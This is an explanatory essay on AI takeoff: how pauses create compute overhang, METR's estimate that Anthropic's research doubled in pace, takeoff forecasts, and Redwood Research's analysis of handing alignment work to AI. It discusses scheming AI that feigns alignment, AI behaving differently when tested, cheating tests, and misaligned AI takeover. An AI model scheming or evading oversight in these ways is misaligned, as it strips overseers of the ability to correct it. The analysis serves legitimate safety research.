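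The post therefore concludes that pausing software research could make takeoff faster if spending continued, and that reaching the threshold early by expensive means might be safer. A company that used elaborate tools to get expert-level research out of a weaker model in 2029 might afford only ten AI researchers, compared with 10,000 in 2030.

The author calls the numbers illustrative and spent 33 hours on the post. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a hundred times as many copies produce ten times as much research (p = 0.5). At p = 0.3, they would produce only about four times as much, which would weaken the case for spending less and improving software more.

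### The case that delay makes the jump bigger

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought it would be safest if human-level AI arrived soon and takeoff was slow. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders try to give the strongest version of the reasoning behind this view, though neither fully accepts it.

Their case begins with the advantages of a slow takeoff without jumps, which lets developers use each generation of AI to help align the next and gives governments time to respond to what they see. Such a takeoff is more likely if it starts soon, because there are still few leading developers and may be relatively little spare compute. Better chips or much more investment could add to the spare compute later. Regulation could also add to it. For example, a moratorium on large training runs stops developers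 from using compute while the supply keeps growing.

The argument also holds only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. The outsiders think it is, because researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems and legislators would have something definite to regulate. If so, a leading developer might do best to use up the available overhang now, even though this brings powerful AI sooner. The outsiders add a last condition, that people can get through a slow takeoff safely at all, and say they understand this part least.

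One reader guessed that a pause gains six months now but loses three months of takeoff later. That trade is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months now. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the three lost months would be worth 30 present ones. Both calculations assume that the pause would shorten takeoff.

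### Replies

A pause can cover more than training runs. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a treaty that would also restrict research into better algorithms and place all large groups of AI chips under monitoring. Factories could keep making chips, so the world's stock would still grow, but under inspection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes caps on chip production among its measures. One reader of the case for short timelines pointed out that chips may be easier to limit because they depend on a fragile supply chain in which a few companies could slow everyone down.

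Software progress is harder to stop. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a secret project with a tenth of the compute of a paused leader would catch up in a little over two years. He expects progress to be slower during a pause, since fewer people would work on algorithms and they would have less compute for experiments.

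Chip production might also fall without any cap. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* notes that AI is one of the main markets for the chips it uses, so a halt to large training runs would reduce the incentive to make better ones. Investors and researchers might also move to other fields. The money could return quickly after a pause, but the researchers would take longer to win back. A reader objected that compute will keep getting cheaper whether or not development of the most advanced AI pauses.

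Demand could also hold up because society could spend years learning to make better use of existing models. Tom Reed describes this "product overhang" in his summary of an interview with an alignment researcher. People would need chips to run the existing models, and developers could later switch the same chips to training.

Even with plenty of compute, progress after a pause might be gradual. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts contrasts a developer that catches up to where it would have been with one that resumes at its old rate, and expects something in between. A very large training run goes better if the developer has recently done one a tenth of the size. A paused developer also misses the revenue, data and research help that better models would have brought. And a government could raise a limit on training compute in stages instead of lifting it all at once.

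AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external stopped a technology while its main ingredient kept improving, and rapid catch-up growth followed. The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, and wartime work produced the jet engine. After a jet-powered car took the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite reach the old trend.

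That is one partial case in a large sample, and the group concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or slower. The comparison is weaker than the sample size suggests, because few of those technologies depended on a single input that can be bought as heavily as AI depends on compute.

### A two-year pause in numbers

Suppose a pause begins when AI needs three times as much effective compute to reach the threshold that opens the window. The pause lasts two years, and the world's AI compute triples each year, so developers have nine times as much at the end. They use the full increase in one training run, which takes AI to three times the opening threshold. Effective compute then has to grow another 333-fold before the window closes. If it grows tenfold a year, as it has recently, that takes 30 months. Without a pause, the window would have lasted 36 months.

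The outcome depends on what else stops:

| During the two-year pause | Jump at the end | Window that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and software both improve threefold a year | 81 times | 19 months |
| Chips grow threefold a year, software stops | 9 times | 30 months |
| No new chips, software improves threefold a year | 9 times | 30 months |
| Factories keep output flat, software stops | 3.2 times | 36 months |
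| No new chips, software stops | None | 36 months |

A pause that stops neither chip production nor software research shortens the window by almost half, but the loss is almost zero if software research stops and chip output merely stops growing. The table assumes complete catch-up, so the replies above would all move the upper rows toward 36 months. If progress accelerates during the window, a jump removes a larger share of it, because AI skips the early, slow part.

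If the pause instead begins just as the window opens, people have 24 months with AI at the opening threshold. Another 13 months remain even after an 81-fold jump, for a total of 37. The overhang cancels the extra time from the pause, but it doesn't make the window shorter than it would have been without one. People do lose experience with the systems in between, which is why Ajeya Cotra would prefer slow, steady progress to a stop and restart.

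A limit on AI development can also account for the overhang from the start. *AI breakout time* proposes setting the limit by how long a skilled team would need to build dangerous AI if it broke the rules. As chips and software improved, that time would shrink, so the limit would have to become stricter to keep the same margin.

### How much spare compute would a pause build up now?

Threefold annual growth is somewhat high for the end of 2026. The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, but the amount that chipmakers add each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions kept growing at the recent rate, the world would have about six times as much compute after a two-year pause as at the start. If factories kept output at today's level, it would have 2.8 times as much.

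Chip shortages make the higher figure hard to exceed. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, reports that chip production has become a bottleneck and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Most chips made during a two-year pause would therefore come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

Memory is especially scarce. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. They used only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor production. Chipmakers could divert more processors from phones and computers, but hardly any high-bandwidth memory is left to divert. Its price rose sharply in early 2026.

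Chips also need electricity. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that, according to the International Energy Agency, delays in grid connections are limiting the growth of data centers. A pause would give utilities time to connect waiting sites, so some of the compute held back today would be ready when the pause ended.

Money could run short before memory or power does. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within the year. They would then need outside finance to keep building, and lenders would have less reason to provide it if nobody could train a larger model.

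*Against "argument from overhang risk"* treats a hardware shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sharp jump. A commenter replied that three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, could give a developer 64 times as much compute for the same money after three years. Growth of 2.5-fold a year, including both better chips and more of them, comes to about 16-fold over the same three years.

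For a two-year pause that covered only training, an overhang of roughly three to six times therefore seems reasonable. That equals five to ten months of AI progress at the recent rate, before any software gains. The number of copies could rise faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two more years at that rate would create room for 21 times as many agents of a given size.

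### A change of paradigm

These examples all assume that AI keeps improving through deep learning, the present method of training large networks on data. The largest overhang would come from a new method that needed far less compute, because all the chips built for deep learning would then be spare capacity. Scher and colleagues expect other approaches to need much less compute if they ever succeed, and they caution that a major innovation might come with little warning.

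If someone discovered how to make AI learn as efficiently as a person, training it would take about 10²⁴ operations, which is Davidson and Houlden's rough figure for a human lifetime of learning. Vladimir Nesov estimated that training the largest models of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If that training lasted four months, the same chips could perform a human lifetime of learning in about two hours, then run some 130,000 copies of the resulting AI at human speed. A training run that used a hundred times as many operations as a human lifetime would take nine days.

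In that case, the window for the new kind of AI could last only days. Its developer might have an AI that is useful for research on Monday and a system trained with a hundred times the computation by the middle of the following week. Human review, which already limits how much safety work fits into a month, would hardly have begun.

A real discovery would probably take longer to exploit. The first version of a new method rarely works well at scale, its inventors would need to write software that runs it efficiently on existing chips, and more computation might not make it much more capable. Even so, past design changes have produced bursts of progress. AI Impacts describes how progress in optical cables stalled until engineers combined three changes. Performance then rose quickly back to its earlier trend.

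Today's language models could do years of safety work before any such discovery. The software patches and biological defenses they produced would still be useful afterwards, but methods for interpreting or training language models might not be if the new systems worked differently.

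## How fast is AI speeding up its own development today?

Most models of takeoff rely on data from years when people did nearly all AI research. By late 2026, AI was doing enough of the work for outsiders to try to measure its effect. The most detailed attempt is by the nonprofit METR. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the speed-up.

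If AI research moved at twice its ordinary pace, a window that spans three years of ordinary progress would last 18 months. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or three times the ordinary one, which would make the window 28 or 12 months. These figures assume a constant pace, but the pace could rise because AI still had much of the research left to take over.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

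Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR to do the study. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. While the study was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague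 without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The result also depends on how METR assumes the difficulty of test questions is distributed. A different assumption stretches some parts of the scale and shrinks others, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

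| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same analysis with other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, using all the evidence | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

METR suggests that the figure in the third row may be low because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The choice of baseline also matters. If the company was progressing unusually slowly before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like a speed-up. Most of the team, but not all, settled on a doubling.

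The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was only a single jump, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and no other change in the trend. Outsiders could easily have missed the change because the released models alone could be read that way, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR dated the unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, but it did not ask to try them itself.

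A lasting acceleration also surprised people who follow AI development closely. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this judgment substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

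After Mythos Preview appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested other explanations for the acceleration. Anthropic might simply have caught up with its rivals, or it might have trained an unusually large model. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which hinted that it was about five times as large. A developer can't repeat a leap of that size every few months. METR later checked the training figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

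Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he later had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a larger supply of chips for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for less of it, and part of the speed-up would fade once the supply of chips stopped growing so fast.

Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this, because the company had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, since a rival that copied the methods would also reduce the time available for safety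 work. But readers have to trust METR for the 80 percent figure. METR has no obvious motive to exaggerate, and it disclosed where the redactions affected its conclusions, though it also noted that criticizing them could make it lose access to companies in future.

Anthropic had given a milder account in its public risk report three months earlier, in August, saying that AI had significantly sped up its research but had less than doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

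The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. She now works at METR but took no part in the review and saw only the public version.

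METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety work, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The best evidence on how fast the time available for safety work is shrinking therefore doesn't show how much safety work Anthropic is doing in that time.

### Longer tasks, but a steady trend

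METR also regularly measures the time horizon of public models from all developers. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take a human. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

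If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month (about 170 hours) by September 2027 and a working year about thirteen months later. Nobody knows what horizon full automation requires, so these dates are not a forecast of it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to base its model on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, because it is unclear which horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

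The doubling time does not appear to have shortened recently. An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, put it at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, practically the same as the new figure. This is evidence against a broad acceleration in 2026, but it is weak because METR changed its tasks and tested only public models. Each doubling also adds twice as many hours of work as the last, so progress could be accelerating on other scales even if the doubling time stays constant.

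The same analysis found that the Epoch Capabilities Index had begun rising about twice as fast in early 2024, well before AI did much research on its own. The pace of progress can therefore double for reasons that have little to do with the software-only feedback loop. METR's comparison with Anthropic's past uses a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling in 2026 came on top of a pace that was already fast by historical standards.

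Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted steady and accelerating growth curves to the history of four measures of AI capability, then checked which curves best predicted results left out of the fitting. The accelerating curves clearly did better on three of the measures, but Epoch AI found no strong evidence of acceleration on the fourth. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new type of model can raise the pace of progress for a few years without starting a feedback loop.

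### Why twice the progress takes ten times the labor

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows why a doubling of overall progress implies that AI has much more than doubled each researcher's output.

Capability grows through more training compute and better software, and faster research speeds up only the software improvements. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. Doubling total progress from two units to four would then require software progress to triple, because training compute would still contribute only one.

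Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of software progress grows with the square root of each:

pace of software progress = √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

Here "labor" and "computing power" mean multiples of what the old trend would have supplied. If computing power stays on trend, tripling the pace takes nine times the labor. The table gives the same calculation for other speed-ups, assuming that AI is the only cause:

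| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | 3 times as much |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast | 6 times as much |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 times as much |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 25 times as much |

Cotra estimates four to nine times the labor, a range that allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's part in it. She then corrects for the fact that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labor needed to hold the new pace keeps rising. Her rough guess for October 2026 is ten times the labor, but she stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

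She means researchers who do everything ten times as fast, not ten times as many people. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a company would need almost 40 times as many researchers to triple software progress by hiring alone.

Tadepalli's doubts about chips greatly affect this calculation. If Anthropic's experiments had four times the computing power that the old trend would have given them, that alone would double the pace of software progress. Labor would then have to rise only 2.25-fold to account for the rest, which would still be a large gain from AI but far less than tenfold.

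In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that little could be learned about the level of risk from a staff survey, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people judge such things poorly.

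Records of code are less subjective, but they measure quantity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much of the gain was real. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

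A simplified version shows how such a result can arise. If coding and all other research work count equally, eight times the code with the same amount of other work multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding counts for only a third, output doubles. If the AI also writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the eightfold gain in code is only fourfold, and the output multipliers fall to 2 and about 1.6.

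### Writing the experiment and choosing it

A research idea might take two days to program, three days to run and one day to interpret. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the whole cycle shrinks from 6 days to 4.2, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Nearly all the remaining time is spent running the experiment on chips and having a person decide what the result means and what to try next.

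Faster programming changes which experiments people attempt. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that it now tried far more of them. If one idea in twenty works, a team that tests 60 ideas instead of 20 will find three good ones instead of one, but it will need three times the computing power. When chips are scarce, a researcher who can pick out ideas with a one-in-ten chance of working will find as many good ones as the team would by doubling its chips.

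AI is much weaker at setting research priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, people still do this work, while AI agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. In some projects, the agents also propose and test their own ideas.

The division fits the fact that AI learns best from quick, reliable scores. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then it may be unclear whether the choice or the execution caused a failure.

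METR added tasks of this kind to its November update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed such open-ended tests and was not surprised by the poor results, but he thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

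These tasks resemble the work Anthropic's researchers still do themselves. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the gap may close. If the gap closes slowly, it will hold back alignment work most, because so much of that work depends on the same kind of judgment.

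### Forecasts of takeoff

Forecasters use different start and end points for takeoff, so their numbers are easy to misread. Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy starts when AI can do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy. His best guess was that AI would be able to do all of them about three years later, and would probably reach superintelligence in less than another year. In her October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra used about 12 months as the default time from full automation of AI research to vastly superhuman AI.

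Because of METR's report, she now thinks a simple extrapolation, in which each gain in capability speeds up the researchers further, implies superintelligence within a year of November 2026. She calls the extrapolation naive, and it is not a forecast of the most likely outcome. It starts from the present, when people still direct the research, so if full automation arrived six months into that year, only six months of takeoff would remain, half her earlier default.

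The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts on November 10. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts focus on two milestones. The first, a "superhuman AI researcher", is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the first milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that the second arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

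| Forecast | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that can do all of them | About 3 years, then probably under 1 more to superintelligence |
| Cotra, speaking to 80,000 Hours in October 2025 | Full automation of AI research | Vastly superhuman AI | About 12 months |
| Cotra, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Under 12 months, if acceleration compounds |
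| Davidson's toy model, as used by Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 12 months, if the software loop accelerates |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, likely in 2027 | AI better than top experts at nearly everything | 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028, so possibly under a year |

The last row ends short of vastly superhuman AI, so it understates the full length of takeoff. But this earlier endpoint may be more relevant to the period available for using AI on safety work, since an AI that outperforms every human expert could well be dangerous enough to end that period.

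Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (Simply adding 80 percent of a doubling would give 1.8.) They reached their dates by several methods. If progress continued at its recent rate, a measure of how well AI chooses experiments would reach the first milestone between July and September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.

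The earliest date comes from the group's full model, which includes the feedback loop. Lifland and colleagues ran it many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In half of those runs, the superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. But this method relies on a part of the model that nobody had taken very seriously. In August, even the member with the shortest forecasts gave such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, which fits the slower start, the dates moved later. The model has just failed badly and the members are still unsure why, so it is a weak basis for a forecast to the month.

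Other forecasters have moved in the same direction, though they still disagree. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. His estimate covers when the time for using AI on safety work might run out, but not whether takeoff would be complete by then. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

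### Which readings would change the forecasts?

The 2026 data are much better evidence of when full automation will arrive than of how long takeoff will last afterwards. A company could reach full automation in 2027 and then slow down for lack of chips, or reach it in 2030 and complete takeoff in weeks.

Davidson and Houlden assumed that full automation would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with 8 as the middle value. If METR's central estimate is right, and software supplies half of progress, software was already improving about three times as fast while people still made the important decisions. AI that could do all of the work should speed it up further. In that case, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range looks too low, and a slow first few months looks less likely than the range implies.

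The low values remain possible if METR's 1.4 is nearer the truth than its 1.9, or if the acceleration came largely from extra chips for experiments. In either case, full automation would also come later and people would have longer to prepare. A one-time jump would have the same effect, though the newest unreleased models fit a lasting change in the trend better.

Tadepalli also objects to the step from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at everything. METR's evidence covers only AI research. Progress in other fields may need data that developers can collect only slowly, such as results from laboratory work or long projects in real organizations. In that case, takeoff could last for years after full automation. The window for using AI on safety work might be shorter, because some dangerous abilities, especially hacking, rely on the same coding skills as AI research.

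Bottlenecks inside AI research would also lengthen the forecasts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has studied the chip shortage closely or has not run into it yet.

Repeating the measurement would help distinguish these readings. If acceleration compounds, the ratio METR estimated at about two should be clearly higher by spring 2027. If AI gave research a one-time boost, the ratio should stay near two, and if the boost came from catching up or from a temporary increase in chips, it should fall. Most of the newest evidence will again come from models that companies have not released. If the shorter forecasts are right, a result published several months late could arrive after much of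 the time for using AI on safety work has passed.

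## Does a short window favour handing the work over to AI?

The shorter the window, the less of the safety work people can do or check themselves. Suppose the window lasts three months and AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Working alone, they could do twelve and a half years' worth of work on a line of research. If people have to do a tenth of that work, for example as reviewers, the speed-up falls to about 8.5 times, and only a little over two years' worth gets done in the three months.

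In a later essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith explains why he stopped asking how hard it would be for people alone to learn how to build an aligned superintelligence. An easier first goal is AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Anyone able to align a superintelligence could also build this weaker AI, and people might be able to build it even if they could never align a superintelligence themselves. Developers already take the same approach to making AI more capable, since nobody expects people to design a superintelligence without AI help.

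Competition strengthens the case for letting AI work unsupervised. A developer that stops to check everything uses up its lead time, and the company that overtakes it may be less careful. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible AI company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. The roadmap predicts that real companies will raise capability too fast and delay handoff because they want to stay involved. AI systems would end up running the project anyway once people were too slow to follow it, without anyone having decided to hand it over. If that is the likely alternative, a planned handoff to tested AI looks much better.

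The fullest treatment of how to hand the work over is *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be misaligned. Redwood holds that if a developer is in a great hurry and can't get more time, a rushed handover is probably the best strategy left, but warns that it would pose huge risks and that more time would be much better. The post explicitly doesn't argue that rushing is the best strategy in that situation. It asks how to make a rushed handover go as well as possible, so the case for a rushed handover rests mostly on the argument from speed.

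### Just above the minimum

In a full handoff, AI systems do the research, build their successors, deal with dangers from rival projects and decide strategy, and people give up the ability to stop them if they turn out to be misaligned. A handoff can also be partial, for instance if people keep the strategic decisions while AI does the research.

Redwood advises handing the work over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires, probably about as capable as top human experts. More capable AI is more likely to be scheming (pretending to be aligned while working toward other aims). It is also harder to oversee, and people have less chance of recovering if they were wrong to trust it.

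Weaker AI works more slowly, but this drawback is smaller than it seems. Suppose people need three months to prepare the handoff, and the AI then has work to do that would take people 20 months. At 20 times human speed, that work takes a month, for a total of four months. At 500 times human speed, it takes about a day, but the total only falls to about three months because the preparation takes just as long. The first AI can also decide later whether to build a faster AI and hand the work over to it.

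The plan doesn't require the first AI to be perfect. Redwood hopes that an AI that is aligned, wise and competent enough would make its successor better in all three respects, and that the successor would do the same for the next. The AIs would remain open to correction by some group of people, who would still decide long-term questions such as how the world should be governed. Redwood calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like it exists, but much less sure how hard it is to get into.

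The minimum capability AI needs to take over the work might also be dangerously high. Some of the work involves questions with very little data, so it may require AI that learns from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. Such an AI could learn from far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, and might become vastly superhuman within a month. Redwood guesses that handoff doesn't need this kind of learning. If it does, there is hardly any gap between AI that is good enough to take over the work and AI that is too powerful to trust with it.

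### The price in months of lead

Keeping each new generation of AI inside the basin takes work beyond making it more capable. Redwood calls this a tax and measures it against the effort that goes into capability. The tax could be close to zero if people find alignment methods that keep working as AI improves, but it could also be ten times the capability effort.

A developer that pays the tax advances more slowly than a rival that doesn't, so it needs a lead to begin with. If both have the same chips and spend all their effort on these two kinds of work, the sum is simple:

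lead time needed = tax × time the rival takes

The rival's time starts when AI is just good enough for handoff. It ends when AI is so capable that its owner could easily bring the remaining dangers under control, or when software progress runs out, whichever comes first.

| Time the rival takes | Tax of 20 percent | Tax of 100 percent | Tax of ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 days | 1 month | 10 months |
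| 6 months | 5 weeks | 6 months | 5 years |
| 12 months | 10 weeks | 1 year | 10 years |

If the tax is a fixed proportion, a faster takeoff reduces the lead that the AI systems need after the handoff, which is a point in favour of handoff when the window is short. But the months people spend preparing and testing beforehand don't shrink in the same way, so they make up a growing share of the total.

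The AI systems could also gain some of the lead themselves by arranging a deal with rivals, persuading governments to slow everyone down, or giving competitors better alignment methods. They then wouldn't need the full lead at the start, as long as they gained time as fast as they used it. Redwood also expects the tax to fall, because alignment work probably depends more on thinking and less on chips than capability research does, and thinking would be plentiful by then.

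### Ninety percent, given a good start

Redwood estimates that AI systems given a good start would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month. It puts a question mark after the figure, which depends heavily on what counts as a good start.

For most of the post, Redwood assumes that someone has already made sure the AI isn't scheming, that nobody has tampered with its training or hijacked it afterwards, and that it doesn't behave differently when it knows it is being tested. The AI must also be good at messy, open-ended work that people can't check, and must honestly try to do it well. Ruling out scheming doesn't guarantee this, because the AI could still mislead people through honest mistakes of the kind Bowkis and colleagues describe.

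Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its AI isn't scheming and, if it isn't, a 60 percent chance that it is otherwise good enough for handoff. Suppose also that a bad start always ends badly. Even if the 90 percent is right, the chance that everything goes well is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 38 percent. The first two numbers are invented, but they show how a rushed handoff could be more likely to fail than to succeed even though the last step is fairly safe.

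The roadmap, which shares an author with Redwood's post, is more pessimistic about the whole plan. The *Distillation* calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" even if a responsible company leads by up to a year and follows the advice. The two judgments are compatible because most of the danger comes before the good start is reached.

The company's leaders could also undermine a handover that starts well. An AI with sound judgment might tell them to slow down, and they might overrule it or train it to stop giving that advice. Redwood thinks this would destroy some of the value of handing over the work.

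### Testing an AI before trusting it

If the research moves too fast for people to supervise, they also have too little time to find out whether the AI deserves their trust. Redwood describes several ways to test this, most of which depend on human labor and judgment.

One test is to give the AI a problem from a field that people know well but the AI doesn't. A developer could remove string theory from the training data, ask the AI to develop the subject from an early stage, and have physicists judge how sensibly it proceeded. Researchers could also see whether the AI reproduces or improves on unpublished findings, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's unpublished work, which is roughly the kind the AI would have to do. Other tests give the AI an easy chance to cheat.

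These tests use tasks that people can judge, but the handoff is for tasks that they can't. To estimate how the AI would behave on those tasks, a developer could train versions of it with weaker supervision and measure how much worse they behave on harder work. If behavior barely changes, the training method may still be reliable on tasks that nobody can check. If it gets much worse, the AI has probably learned to satisfy its supervisors instead of doing the work well.

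Some of the most important tasks are too risky to run as tests, such as building a smarter AI or pressing a government to change its policy. A developer that keeps adjusting an AI until it passes may also overfit it to the tests, so that it passes them without doing as well on real work. Redwood expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if it has to happen within a few months, and much easier with a few years.

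A short window makes the time spent on supervision a greater loss, which favors handoff, but it also makes a bad handoff more likely. Speed therefore justifies handing over only if the alternatives are worse. If handing over has a 20 percent chance of going well and being overtaken by a careless rival has a 10 percent chance, handing over is the better option, though it still has an 80 percent chance of failing. Redwood thinks that with little enough time, it could make sense to hand over as a "hail mary" to AI that is probably scheming. The case for handoff would then depend entirely on how bad the alternatives are, and it would no longer hold if someone found a way to gain more time.

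### Carlsmith's three objections

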